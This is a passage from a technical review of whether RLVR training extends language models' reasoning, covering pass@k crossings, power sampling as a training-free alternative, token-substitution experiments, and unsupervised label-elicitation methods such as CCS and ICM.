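More than half of the lead at the shortest token limit disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish. The short limit hid a crossing in this case, but a short limit can also make RLVR models look worse. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, two RLVR models ran out of tokens more often than their starting model and scored below it at every k. With 8,000 tokens, both beat the starting model's single-try accuracy, and the results did not support a crossing.

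For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that were not in DeepScaleR's training set, allowed 32,000 tokens and drew 128 samples per problem. DeepScaleR led its base model by 7.6 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. ProRL led by 11.4 points at k = 1 and trailed by 2.1 at k = 128. Both crossings met the criterion, with the first loss somewhere between about 11 and 63 samples. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no loss that met the criterion, and one of them, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, was still 0.8 points ahead at k = 128.

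Some crossings are therefore real, but they are smaller than the early plots suggested, and RLVR does not always produce them. Nearly all the open research uses models of at most 32 billion parameters because of the cost, as Wen and colleagues note, so it provides little evidence about much larger ones.

### Which problems training loses

With 128 tries at each of Yang's 1,060 problems, the starting model solved 33 that DeepScaleR never did and 33 that ProRL never did. Each trained model also solved about a dozen that the starting model did not. Yang points out that the pass@k curves no longer cross if we remove each model's 33 lost problems, but this is mostly arithmetic. At k = 128, the difference between the models is the number of problems gained minus the number lost, divided by the total, so the trained model cannot be behind once the losses are removed.

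More than 99% of the trained models' responses to these problems ended normally with an answer in the required format. Over half gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on problems of similar difficulty that the trained model sometimes solved. Yang then gave ProRL the opening of a correct solution written by the starting model and let it continue. Even when given 4,096 tokens of correct reasoning, it reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

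Failing a problem k times does not prove that a model has lost the ability to solve it. In the earlier experiment with a 16,000-token limit, ProRL failed in 256 tries to solve 22 problems that the starting model had solved. After 4,352 tries, it had solved nine of them but not the other 13.

Training can also have very different effects on problems that look equally hard. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and never solved the other. According to Yang's fitted models, training made hard problems easier on average, and the losses came from a small minority. Most of the hard problems became easier to solve, so "narrowing" is a misleading word for this effect.

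To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from differences between public models, Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in five ways and tested the results on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 samples for the hard ones. The four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and were still 10 to 17 problems behind at k = 4,096. Only one of the four crossings met the criterion, and all four final differences were small enough to be due to chance. A version fine-tuned on 1,405 written solutions finished 24 problems ahead of the base model, which is hard to explain by chance. This fits the earlier result on distillation, where the training data also contained solutions that the model had not written.

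### Strategies shared across problems

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers a mathematical account of why some problems get harder and when the curves must cross. The model has a fixed list of strategies and chooses strategy j with probability w_j, whatever the problem. If strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, the success rate on that problem is

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj

Training is an exponential tilt over strategies:

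new w_j ∝ w_j · exp(τ f_j)

Here f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. Training makes strategies that work on many problems more probable and the others less probable, even on problems that only the others can solve.

Suppose nine out of ten problems require algebra, the tenth requires a geometric construction, and each method works half the time on the problems that require it. The base model picks algebra 80% of the time and geometry 20%. Averaged over all problems, algebra succeeds 0.45 of the time and geometry 0.05, so training favours algebra. Once the model picks algebra 99% of the time, pass@1 has risen from 0.37 to 0.45, but success on the geometry problem has fallen from 0.10 to 0.005. The trained model has a higher pass@k than the base model for up to five samples, but a lower one from six onwards. At k = 16, the trained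 model scores 0.91 and the base model 0.98.

Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problem, any gain in pass@1 must make at least one problem harder. Whether the curves then cross depends on the hardest problems, because they account for nearly all the remaining failures at large k. If only strategies with below-average success can solve these problems, as in the example, the curves must cross. If a widely useful strategy also works on them, training can make them easier, and the base model may never overtake the trained one, even though some other problem has become harder. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, concentrating on it makes no problem harder.

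Liu presents the results of Yue and colleagues and those of ProRL as two cases of this rule. That is plausible, but Liu neither trained language models nor measured the strategies of existing ones, so we cannot check which case applies to which model. The paper's main empirical example is a published GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the trained model leads its base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and trails it by 0.8 at k = 256. Both figures exactly match those of Yue and colleagues for the same model and benchmark, so this is probably the same experiment rather than independent support.

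Liu also proves that the curves can cross at most once if training keeps the problems in the same order of difficulty. Yang's pair of AIME problems suggests that real training does not keep that order.

The larger claim, that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve, depends on the assumption that training changes neither the model's set of strategies nor the chance that each one works on a given problem. That assumption would be false if the model learned a new strategy or got better at carrying out an old one. A later section covers controlled experiments that test more directly whether RLVR teaches new skills.

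### From reaching an answer to choosing it

When the reasoning is valid and k is a number of samples that someone could actually draw, a high pass@k shows that the model can reach a correct response without further training. Qwen2.5-7B could do so for up to 69% of the 821 competition problems, although it solved only 10% on the first try. It could therefore already reach correct responses to most of the problems that RLVR later made it solve reliably.

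But Yue and colleagues needed the answer key to get the 69%, and anyone without it would still have to identify the correct response. Agreement among the samples may not help. On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL lost, more than half of the responses agreed on a wrong answer, and in about half of these cases that answer was also the starting model's most common mistake.

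## Sampling from a sharpened base model

Power sampling gets better responses from a base model using only the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text, without training, an answer key or a vote. Karan and Du (2025) introduced it in *Reasoning with Sampling* to test the idea that RLVR mostly sharpens what the base model already does. If that is right, sampling from an explicitly sharpened base model should work about as well as RLVR. Their target is the power distribution with exponent α = 4. A response that is twice as likely as another under the base model is 16 times as likely under this target.

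### Why a lower temperature does something different

The usual way to sharpen a model's output is to lower its sampling temperature, τ. At each step, the software raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ, rescales the results to sum to 1, and picks a token. Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 therefore uses the same exponent, 4, as Karan and Du's target, but applies it to one token at a time, without accounting for the text that could follow.

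Suppose a response can start with token A, which has probability 0.6, or token B, which has probability 0.4. Three equally likely continuations follow A, so each complete response starting with A has probability 0.2. Only one continuation follows B, so that response has probability 0.4. With an exponent of 2, low-temperature sampling squares the token probabilities, giving 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so the response starts with A about 69% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of complete responses instead. The three that start with A get 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 in total and the one that starts with B gets 0.4² = 0.16, so the response starts with B about 57% of the time. Raising the exponent to 4 increases both percentages to about 84%.

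Tomihari and Sato derive the general relation between the two methods:

odds of A over B (power) = odds of A over B (low temperature) × exp[(1 − α)(H_A − H_B)]

H_A and H_B are Rényi entropies, which measure how widely probability spreads over the continuations of each token. In the example, H_A is log 3 and H_B is 0, so the odds of A fall from 2.25 to 0.75. Computing H exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, so a rule based only on next-token probabilities cannot reproduce the power distribution in general.

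*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy problem to show how sampling from the power distribution could help with reasoning. A model either guesses an answer, with probability 0.6, or plans first, with probability 0.4. It is right 55% of the time after guessing and 95% of the time after planning, so ordinary sampling gives the right answer 71% of the time. With exponent 4, low temperature mostly picks guessing and raises this to about 74%. The power distribution raises it to 86%, because most of the probability after planning goes to a single answer. But if guessing had reliably led to one wrong answer, the power distribution would have favoured that answer instead.

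### The sampling procedure

Nobody can compute the power distribution's probabilities directly, since that would require a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s that needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Extend the response by a block of 192 tokens, sampled from the base model at temperature 1/4.
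2. Pick a position at random from everything written so far, and regenerate the text from there to the end of the current block.
3. Accept the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}. Otherwise keep the old version.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block. Stop when the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

In step 3, p is the base model's probability and q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The first ratio favours more probable text, and the second corrects for the procedure proposing some versions more often than others.

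In the example with tokens A and B, let α be 2 and let each proposal be a complete new response from the unmodified base model. A proposed move from the response with probability 0.4 to one with probability 0.2 is accepted with probability (0.2/0.4)² × (0.4/0.2) = 0.5. A proposed move in the other direction is always accepted. After enough repetitions, the procedure visits each response with the frequency given by the power distribution, but ten repetitions per block do not guarantee this.

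The amount of text power sampling generates grows with the square of the response's length, because later blocks have more earlier text to rewrite. Responses to the MATH500 benchmark averaged 679 tokens, and Karan and Du estimate that each required generating 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. By the same formula, a response that used all 3,072 tokens would require 40 times as many. They compare the compute needed to run the benchmark to that of one pass of GRPO over a dataset of the same size, with eight responses per problem. However, power sampling needs this extra compute for every new question, whereas GRPO needs it only once, during training.

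### Accuracy compared with GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO models trained only on problems from the MATH dataset. MATH500 contains 500 test problems from that dataset. The other three benchmarks are outside the GRPO models' training domain: HumanEval has 164 programming problems, GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how often a GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred the tested model's response to one written by GPT-4 Turbo, after a correction for length.

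| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.6 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.1 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
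| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, starting model | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.8 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.2 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.7 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.7 |

On MATH500, power sampling came within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. Much of its gain over the base models came from lowering the temperature, which alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 13.0 of the 20.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base scores are low partly because the base models were sampled at temperature 1.

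Power sampling beat GRPO on HumanEval for both Qwen models, by about six and ten problems. GRPO led by two and seven questions on GPQA. These margins are small, but they suggest that the sampling method doesn't depend on which subject a reward covered.

The Phi results are weaker evidence. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, had already been through post-training. GRPO barely improved it even on MATH500, and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval mostly shows that this GRPO training run went badly.

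Karan and Du chose the exponent by comparing accuracy on these tasks, which requires labels. This use of labels probably matters little, since MATH500 accuracy was fairly stable for any exponent above 2.

Power sampling also produced more varied answers than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1 and matched the base model's at the largest k. When Ji and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 100 problems, 83.3% of GRPO's answers were duplicates, compared with 62.5% for their version of power sampling.

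### Cheaper versions

Ji and colleagues avoid the repeated rewriting by estimating what each token leads to. They show that the power distribution's probability for a next token is proportional to

p(token)^α × ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations after that token, each raised to the power α. In the example with exponent 2, A gets 0.6² × 1/3 = 0.12 and B gets 0.4² × 1 = 0.16, as before. Their method takes the eight most likely candidates, samples eight trial continuations for each, and estimates ζ from how probable those continuations are. A statistical correction reduces the bias that comes from dividing one estimate by another. Without it, accuracy fell by 4.3% on average.

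With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the method took 0.22 minutes per problem and reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 2.5 minutes and 74.8% for Karan and Du's procedure. The method also raised the larger Qwen2.5-32B's MATH500 accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8%, but there was no GRPO model of that size for comparison.

Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting over 16 samples. It scored 78.9% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, higher than either form of power sampling and slightly higher than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-7B it scored 67.0%, below their method's 70.8%. Majority voting is therefore a strong alternative to power sampling when answers are easy to compare.

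Another way to save time is to rewrite only where the model is uncertain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is near zero when one token is almost certain. The method skips blocks where every token has low entropy. In the remaining blocks, it restarts just before an uncertain token and compares five candidate rewrites at a time. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the fastest variant ran 3.5 to 12.6 times as fast as Karan and Du's procedure in the same software, depending on the benchmark and entropy threshold.

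The reported accuracies were 75.8% on MATH500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA. Each is the best result from several thresholds, chosen using the test answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with eight random seeds, the gain over ordinary power sampling on MATH500 remained at lower thresholds. On the other two benchmarks, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary power sampling, so the benefit was speed.

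Distillation moves the extra computation into training. Tomihari and Sato fine-tune a model on responses from a power sampler. A single ordinary response from the fine-tuned model can then match or exceed the sampler's accuracy. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, combine sampling and training in one loop. The model generates 16 candidate answers in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen copy of the original model scores each block. The method drops candidates with low weights, copies those with high weights, and trains the model on the finished answers in proportion to their weights.

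Before distillation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% on 250 MATH500 problems with one response per problem, and 79.2% when a sampler used 16 candidates per problem. After distillation, it scored 78.4% with one response, an improvement equal to 94% of the sampler's gain. The training questions were grade-school word problems, and the method never used their answers.

The same team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with both distillation and GRPO for 300 steps. Distillation scored 3.8 points higher on MATH500, 4.0 higher on grade-school problems and 5.4 higher on the AIME. Each difference was only one to two standard errors, and 600 prompts is a very small budget for GRPO. In 39% of its groups, every response received the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. The result suggests that distillation learns faster at the start, but it doesn't show how well GRPO would perform after longer training.

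In another experiment, the team applied distillation after GRPO and raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 accuracy from 64.0% to 73.3%. This GRPO run had therefore not sharpened the model as much as it could have been.

### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers succeed without getting close to their target. In Karan and Du's procedure, two versions of a block can differ in probability by a factor of e¹⁰ or more. The procedure raises that ratio to the fourth power when deciding which version to accept, so it mostly keeps the more probable one.

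They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a later method that grows many candidates in parallel and periodically copies the best ones. In a run with 64 candidates, the weight concentrated on about eight of them within 64 tokens. By the end, the 64 candidates had only six different openings among them.

The researchers then built a simpler search that doesn't target the power distribution. It generates 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, this scored 70.0%, almost the same as Power-SMC's 70.6%. Low temperature alone scored 63.1%, and choosing once among finished responses by average token log-probability scored 67.2%. Searching for probable text therefore seems to produce most of the gain, and part of that gain depends on choosing before the responses are complete.

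To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution, increasing the exponent in stages from 1.5 to 4. The results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Method | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low temperature | 75.4% | 35.1% |
| | Power-SMC | 76.9% | 35.8% |
| | Trained to match the target | 78.4% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Low temperature | 41.7% | 29.4% |
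| | Power-SMC | 46.6% | 28.0% |
| | Trained to match the target | 43.6% | 29.2% |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the only true base model of the three, training collapsed into answers too short to be useful. Huang and colleagues found the same bias toward short responses when selecting by log-probability. The samplers avoid it because they don't reach the target. Instruction training may also prevent the collapse, by making very short answers unlikely from the start.

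This is compatible with the gains from distillation. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues keep reducing a finished candidate's weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones, which removes the advantage of stopping early. Their models also fell well short of the target. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained toward an exponent of 4, the strongest sharpening they measured corresponded to an exponent of about 2.

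### How much of the RL gain sampling recovers

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared power sampling with RL models they had trained with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They kept Karan and Du's exponent and number of rewriting steps but raised the token limit to 8,192. Their baseline was ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6, which is stronger than sampling at temperature 1. The substitution column shows results for a hybrid of the base and RL models.

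| MATH-500 accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Substitution | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.1% | 73.5% | 85.3% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 76.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2% | 49.7% | 57.5% | 59.3% |

Power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from RL on the newer models. In Karan and Du's results, it closed 61% and 70% of the gap between low-temperature sampling and GRPO on the two Qwen models, so the baseline temperature cannot explain the whole difference. Power sampling added less on the newer models, 2.4 to 3.5 points compared with 5.8 and 7.8 in Karan and Du's results, and the RL models were further ahead.

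On the AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 16.7% on the 2024 problems with power sampling, 20.0% with ordinary sampling and 26.7% after RL. Power sampling raised the share of AIME responses that ended without an answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition may be a direct effect of the target distribution, since repeated text is easy to predict and therefore probable. The published procedure failed on these long problems, though a better sampler might partly avoid the failure.

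### Borrowing the RL model's choices

For the substitution experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and its RL-trained version on the same partial response. At each step they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. They sampled from the base model as usual if the tokens matched, and used the RL model's token if they didn't. Both models then continued from the resulting text.

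Qwen3-4B-Base and the RL model disagreed at only about 4% of positions. Using the RL model's choice at those positions raised the base model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The RL model scored 19.3%, so the substitution recovered about 90% of its gain over the base model (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

A single token can matter, as one problem from the 2025 AIME shows. The problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation with two families of solutions. One hybrid response had counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the RL model's was "Wait". The response then checked for overlap, mostly in the base model's tokens, found one pair in both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The base model had failed this problem in all 16 attempts,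 although it could evidently carry out the check after "Wait".

This supports the view that the base model already had much of the necessary skill, but it does not show that the base model could have made the right choices unaided. The RL model had been trained using correct answers. It read the text at every step, including the 96% of positions where it changed nothing, and determined the location and content of each change.

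The hybrid's responses averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice the base model's 3,248, so a 4% substitution rate meant about 250 substitutions in a typical response. Each one changed the text from which both models continued.

At each of these positions, the base model gave a different token the highest probability, so the RL model's token had a probability of at most one half. If a particular solution depended on 20 such tokens, the base model would produce all of them less than once in a million attempts. The number of tokens that matter is unknown. Most substitutions in a sample of successful responses only changed the wording, and there may be other ways to reach the answer.

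Some of the gain was easy to get without running the RL model. Every hybrid AIME response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. Although finding this opening required the RL model, forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and then letting it continue on its own raised accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of the RL gain.

Imitating the RL model's later choices was much harder. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with about 0.3 times for the base model. But when the researchers forced "Wait" after certain section headers, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In another test, they started with "Alright" and kept the rule for finding disagreements, but used the base model's most likely token at those positions instead of the RL model's. Accuracy was 14.7%, so always choosing the base model's most likely token there gave only a small part of the benefit.

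The base model's confidence is a good predictor of where RL changes the next-token probabilities most. A classifier that used mainly this confidence, without using the RL model, ranked a strongly changed position above another position about 97% of the time on the 2024 AIME and 98% on the 2025 AIME. Yet when Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only at the positions the classifier flagged, accuracy was 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling, because the base model's probabilities did not identify the better choice at those positions.

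## Searching for labels that fit together

Power sampling scores each response on its own. Other label-free methods answer many questions at once and search for a set of answers that fit together. If a model has a clear concept of correctness, its label for one solution should help to predict its label for another. The best-known method of this kind is internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues published in 2025. On several classification tasks, models trained on ICM's labels were about as accurate as models trained on golden labels.

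### A forerunner that reads activations

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to find knowledge encoded in a model even when its written answers are wrong. For each yes–no question, CCS builds one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and records the model's activations, the internal numbers computed while the model processes each text. It then subtracts the average activations of each group, "Yes" or "No", from those of every text in that group, so that the answer word itself no longer separates the two groups.

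A small classifier, called a probe, turns the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the one for the "No" text, training minimises

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A pair of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a pair of 0.5s. But swapping the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives a loss of 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false. The researchers reported whichever interpretation was more accurate on the test set, which requires labels, but only for one two-way choice per test set.

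Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often, gave 67.2%. A probe trained with labels on the same activations reached 83.7%, so the activations held much information about the right answers that CCS did not find.

CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, the models behaved similarly when the answers in the prompt were correct, so the unusual prompt format may have caused the drop, rather than the wrong answers.

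### How ICM scores a set of labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, work with written labels instead of activations. (This is a different team from the one that proposed CoT-pass@k.) Each example is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a problem, and the model has to label it True or False. For a set D of labelled examples, with claims x and labels y, the score is

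U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

The sum is the mutual predictability. To compute each term, the software puts the other examples and their labels into the prompt and records the probability the base model gives label yᵢ. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between mutual predictability and I(D).

The paper illustrates this with four statements:

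1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements true or false. Only four of these labellings avoid contradiction, because exactly one of statements 1 and 2 can be true, and likewise for 3 and 4. Labelling them False, True, False, True follows a single idea, so each label is easy to predict from the rest. If we prefer honesty to lying but test-hacking to correct code, the labels no longer predict one another well.

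The exact reverse (True, False, True, False) also follows a single idea, harmfulness. Only the word "harmless" in the claims counts against it. The wording of the claims, which people choose, therefore settles the direction that CCS left open.

Giving every example the same label also produces high mutual predictability, because after a long run of Trues the model assigns a high probability to another True. The contradiction count is meant to rule this out, but on its own it can be too weak. Suppose the model gives each label in the sensible assignment a probability of 0.90, given the other three. With natural logarithms and α = 50, the value the researchers started with, the score is about −21. Now suppose the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 when all four are True. The predictability term is then about −10, and the two contradictory pairs, each counted in both orders, subtract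 another 4. The total is about −14, so the nonsensical labelling scores higher than the sensible one.

Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice. Maximising U still left many contradictions, so ICM also repairs them directly.

### The search

With 2,000 examples there are 2^2000 possible labellings, far too many to check. ICM builds up a good one step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
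2. Pick another example, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to examples already labelled. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try each consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep the change anyway with probability exp(−d/T).
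5. Return to step 2, with a slightly lower T.

The rule in step 4 comes from simulated annealing, an optimisation technique that accepts some bad moves early to avoid getting stuck. T starts at 10 and falls slowly. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance at step 1,000. The search can also return to examples it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes.

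ICM needed two to four steps per label on average. When the search rejected too many labels, the researchers lowered α to 20 or 30 without looking at any correct answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the base model on the labels the search found.

### How ICM's labels compare with others

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 base models, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the others. The four tasks were:

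- **GSM8K-verification:** decide whether a proposed solution to a grade-school word problem is correct. The golden labels cover the intermediate steps as well as the answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked those steps against reference solutions.
- **TruthfulQA:** decide whether an answer is true, for questions that invite common misconceptions.
- **Alpaca:** decide which of two responses to a request is more helpful and harmless.
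- **Author gender:** decide which of two blog posts a man wrote.

The table shows test accuracy in per cent after fine-tuning on labels from each source. The last column gives the best result for a CCS probe on the same task.

| Task | Supplied labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 78.1 (golden) | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (golden) | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
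| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | 80.5 (golden) | 79.7 | 77.0 | not reported |

On the three tasks with golden labels, ICM came within about a point of training on those labels, which is close to the variation between training runs. On Alpaca, it did better than training on human labels. However, each human training label came from a single annotator, while the test labels were the majority view of four, so the training labels were noisy and easier to beat than good ones.

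The gender task was meant to test an ability in which models surpass people. Five annotators averaged about 60% accuracy on a sample of 100 test pairs, well below the model. People couldn't have produced good labels by reading the posts, but the golden labels were easy to get because the bloggers had stated their gender.

These experiments compare sources of labels for teaching models to judge existing text. They don't compare ICM with RLVR, because no model in the table learned to solve problems. ICM works only when the model already associates the concept with the wording of the task. It did no better than chance when the hidden rule was that good poems mention the sun.

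An independent group, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), later applied ICM to moral judgements in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They tested four open base models on samples from two benchmarks of human judgements. On Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgements, ICM's labels agreed with people's at least 81% of the time for every model. Fine-tuning on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human ones. Results on the second benchmark, ETHICS, varied by type of judgement. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two situations is more pleasant.

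The same study found that ICM cut errors on statements about human rights from about 12% to 4%. That result is hard to interpret because the benchmark pairs each right with many groups of people and always counts affirming the right as correct. A search that tends to give everything the same label could score well because of that tendency alone.

### An assistant trained on ICM's preferences

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on ICM's labels. For these, the Claude 4 Sonnet base model labeled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels. They then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet with reinforcement learning, over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, code and instruction following.

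The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus judged the two assistants' responses, so the scores measure how highly that model rated them, not whether the mathematics was right or the code ran. Both assistants were also trained against learned preference models, so the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with one trained on answer keys and test suites.

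Tests of the reward models themselves were less favourable to ICM. With 5,000 pairs, the ICM version of the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model averaged 79% on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. The human-supervised version did better, and much of the difference came from difficult chat questions and a mathematics set. Most of the reward models were near chance on these, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM beat human supervision when the human-supervised model had only 512 labels.

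The paper's first version had reported a win, whereas the later version reported a tie. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a post about the first version by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, described an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku that outperformed its human-supervised counterpart, as judged by a Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model. Stronger models made ICM work better, but they also learned more from good human labels.

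The assistant experiment used a larger-scale version of the method instead of the search described above, because 5,000 long examples don't fit in a prompt. In this version, the base model first labels everything directly. The software then splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one part, uses it to relabel the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Where labels conflict, the software chooses the most confident one. This is close to ordinary self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. It has no annealing step and doesn't explicitly calculate U.

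### Which parts of ICM do the work

Wen and colleagues tested whether a pretrained model tolerates so many wrong labels that almost any reasonable set would work. They took correct labels and flipped some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels gave substantially better results in every case. The researchers suspect that ICM's mistakes, unlike random ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task.

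*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports a similar control on survey answers and preferences. With Llama 3.1 70B, examples labelled by ICM gave an average accuracy of 71.7% on a set of global opinion questions, compared with 71.2% for golden labels. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse. However, elicitation did not significantly help for Nigeria or Russia, and it lowered accuracy for Brazil.

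Starting the search from eight wrong labels instead of eight random ones reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. Removing the consistency rules also did little harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search then almost always ended with every example given the same label.

None of this shows that the search for mutually predictable labels is necessary. Random errors are an easy opponent, because any method that uses the model's own predictions will make errors that fit the model's understanding. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same four datasets. They tried these ingredients:

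- **Random examples.** Put a few examples with random labels into the prompt, so that the model sees the format of the task.
- **Consistency.** When labels contradict each other, keep the one that the model is more confident about.
- **Bootstrapping.** Use the model's predictions as the example labels in the next round of prompts.

Methods that used no golden labels often came close to those that did. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one percentage point of prompts with several golden labels. On GSM8K-verification, four random examples raised accuracy by about 10 points over a prompt with no examples, to about 61%, while golden examples reached about 68%. Two rounds of bootstrapping recovered much of the remaining difference. Fine-tuning on the base model's direct predictions, after removing contradictions, nearly matched fine-tuning with golden labels on Alpaca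 and GSM8K-verification, but not on TruthfulQA.

On author gender, one round of bootstrapping was enough to match the accuracy of prompts with golden labels. The team measured the base model's direct accuracy at about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original paper. Accuracy with golden labels was about 78%, slightly lower than in the original paper, so any method could gain only about 3 points.

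Part of the difference may come from a stray space at the end of the original prompts. Llama's word tokens usually include the preceding space, so after a separate space the model mostly predicts a number. Removing the space improved direct accuracy slightly and improved accuracy with random examples more.

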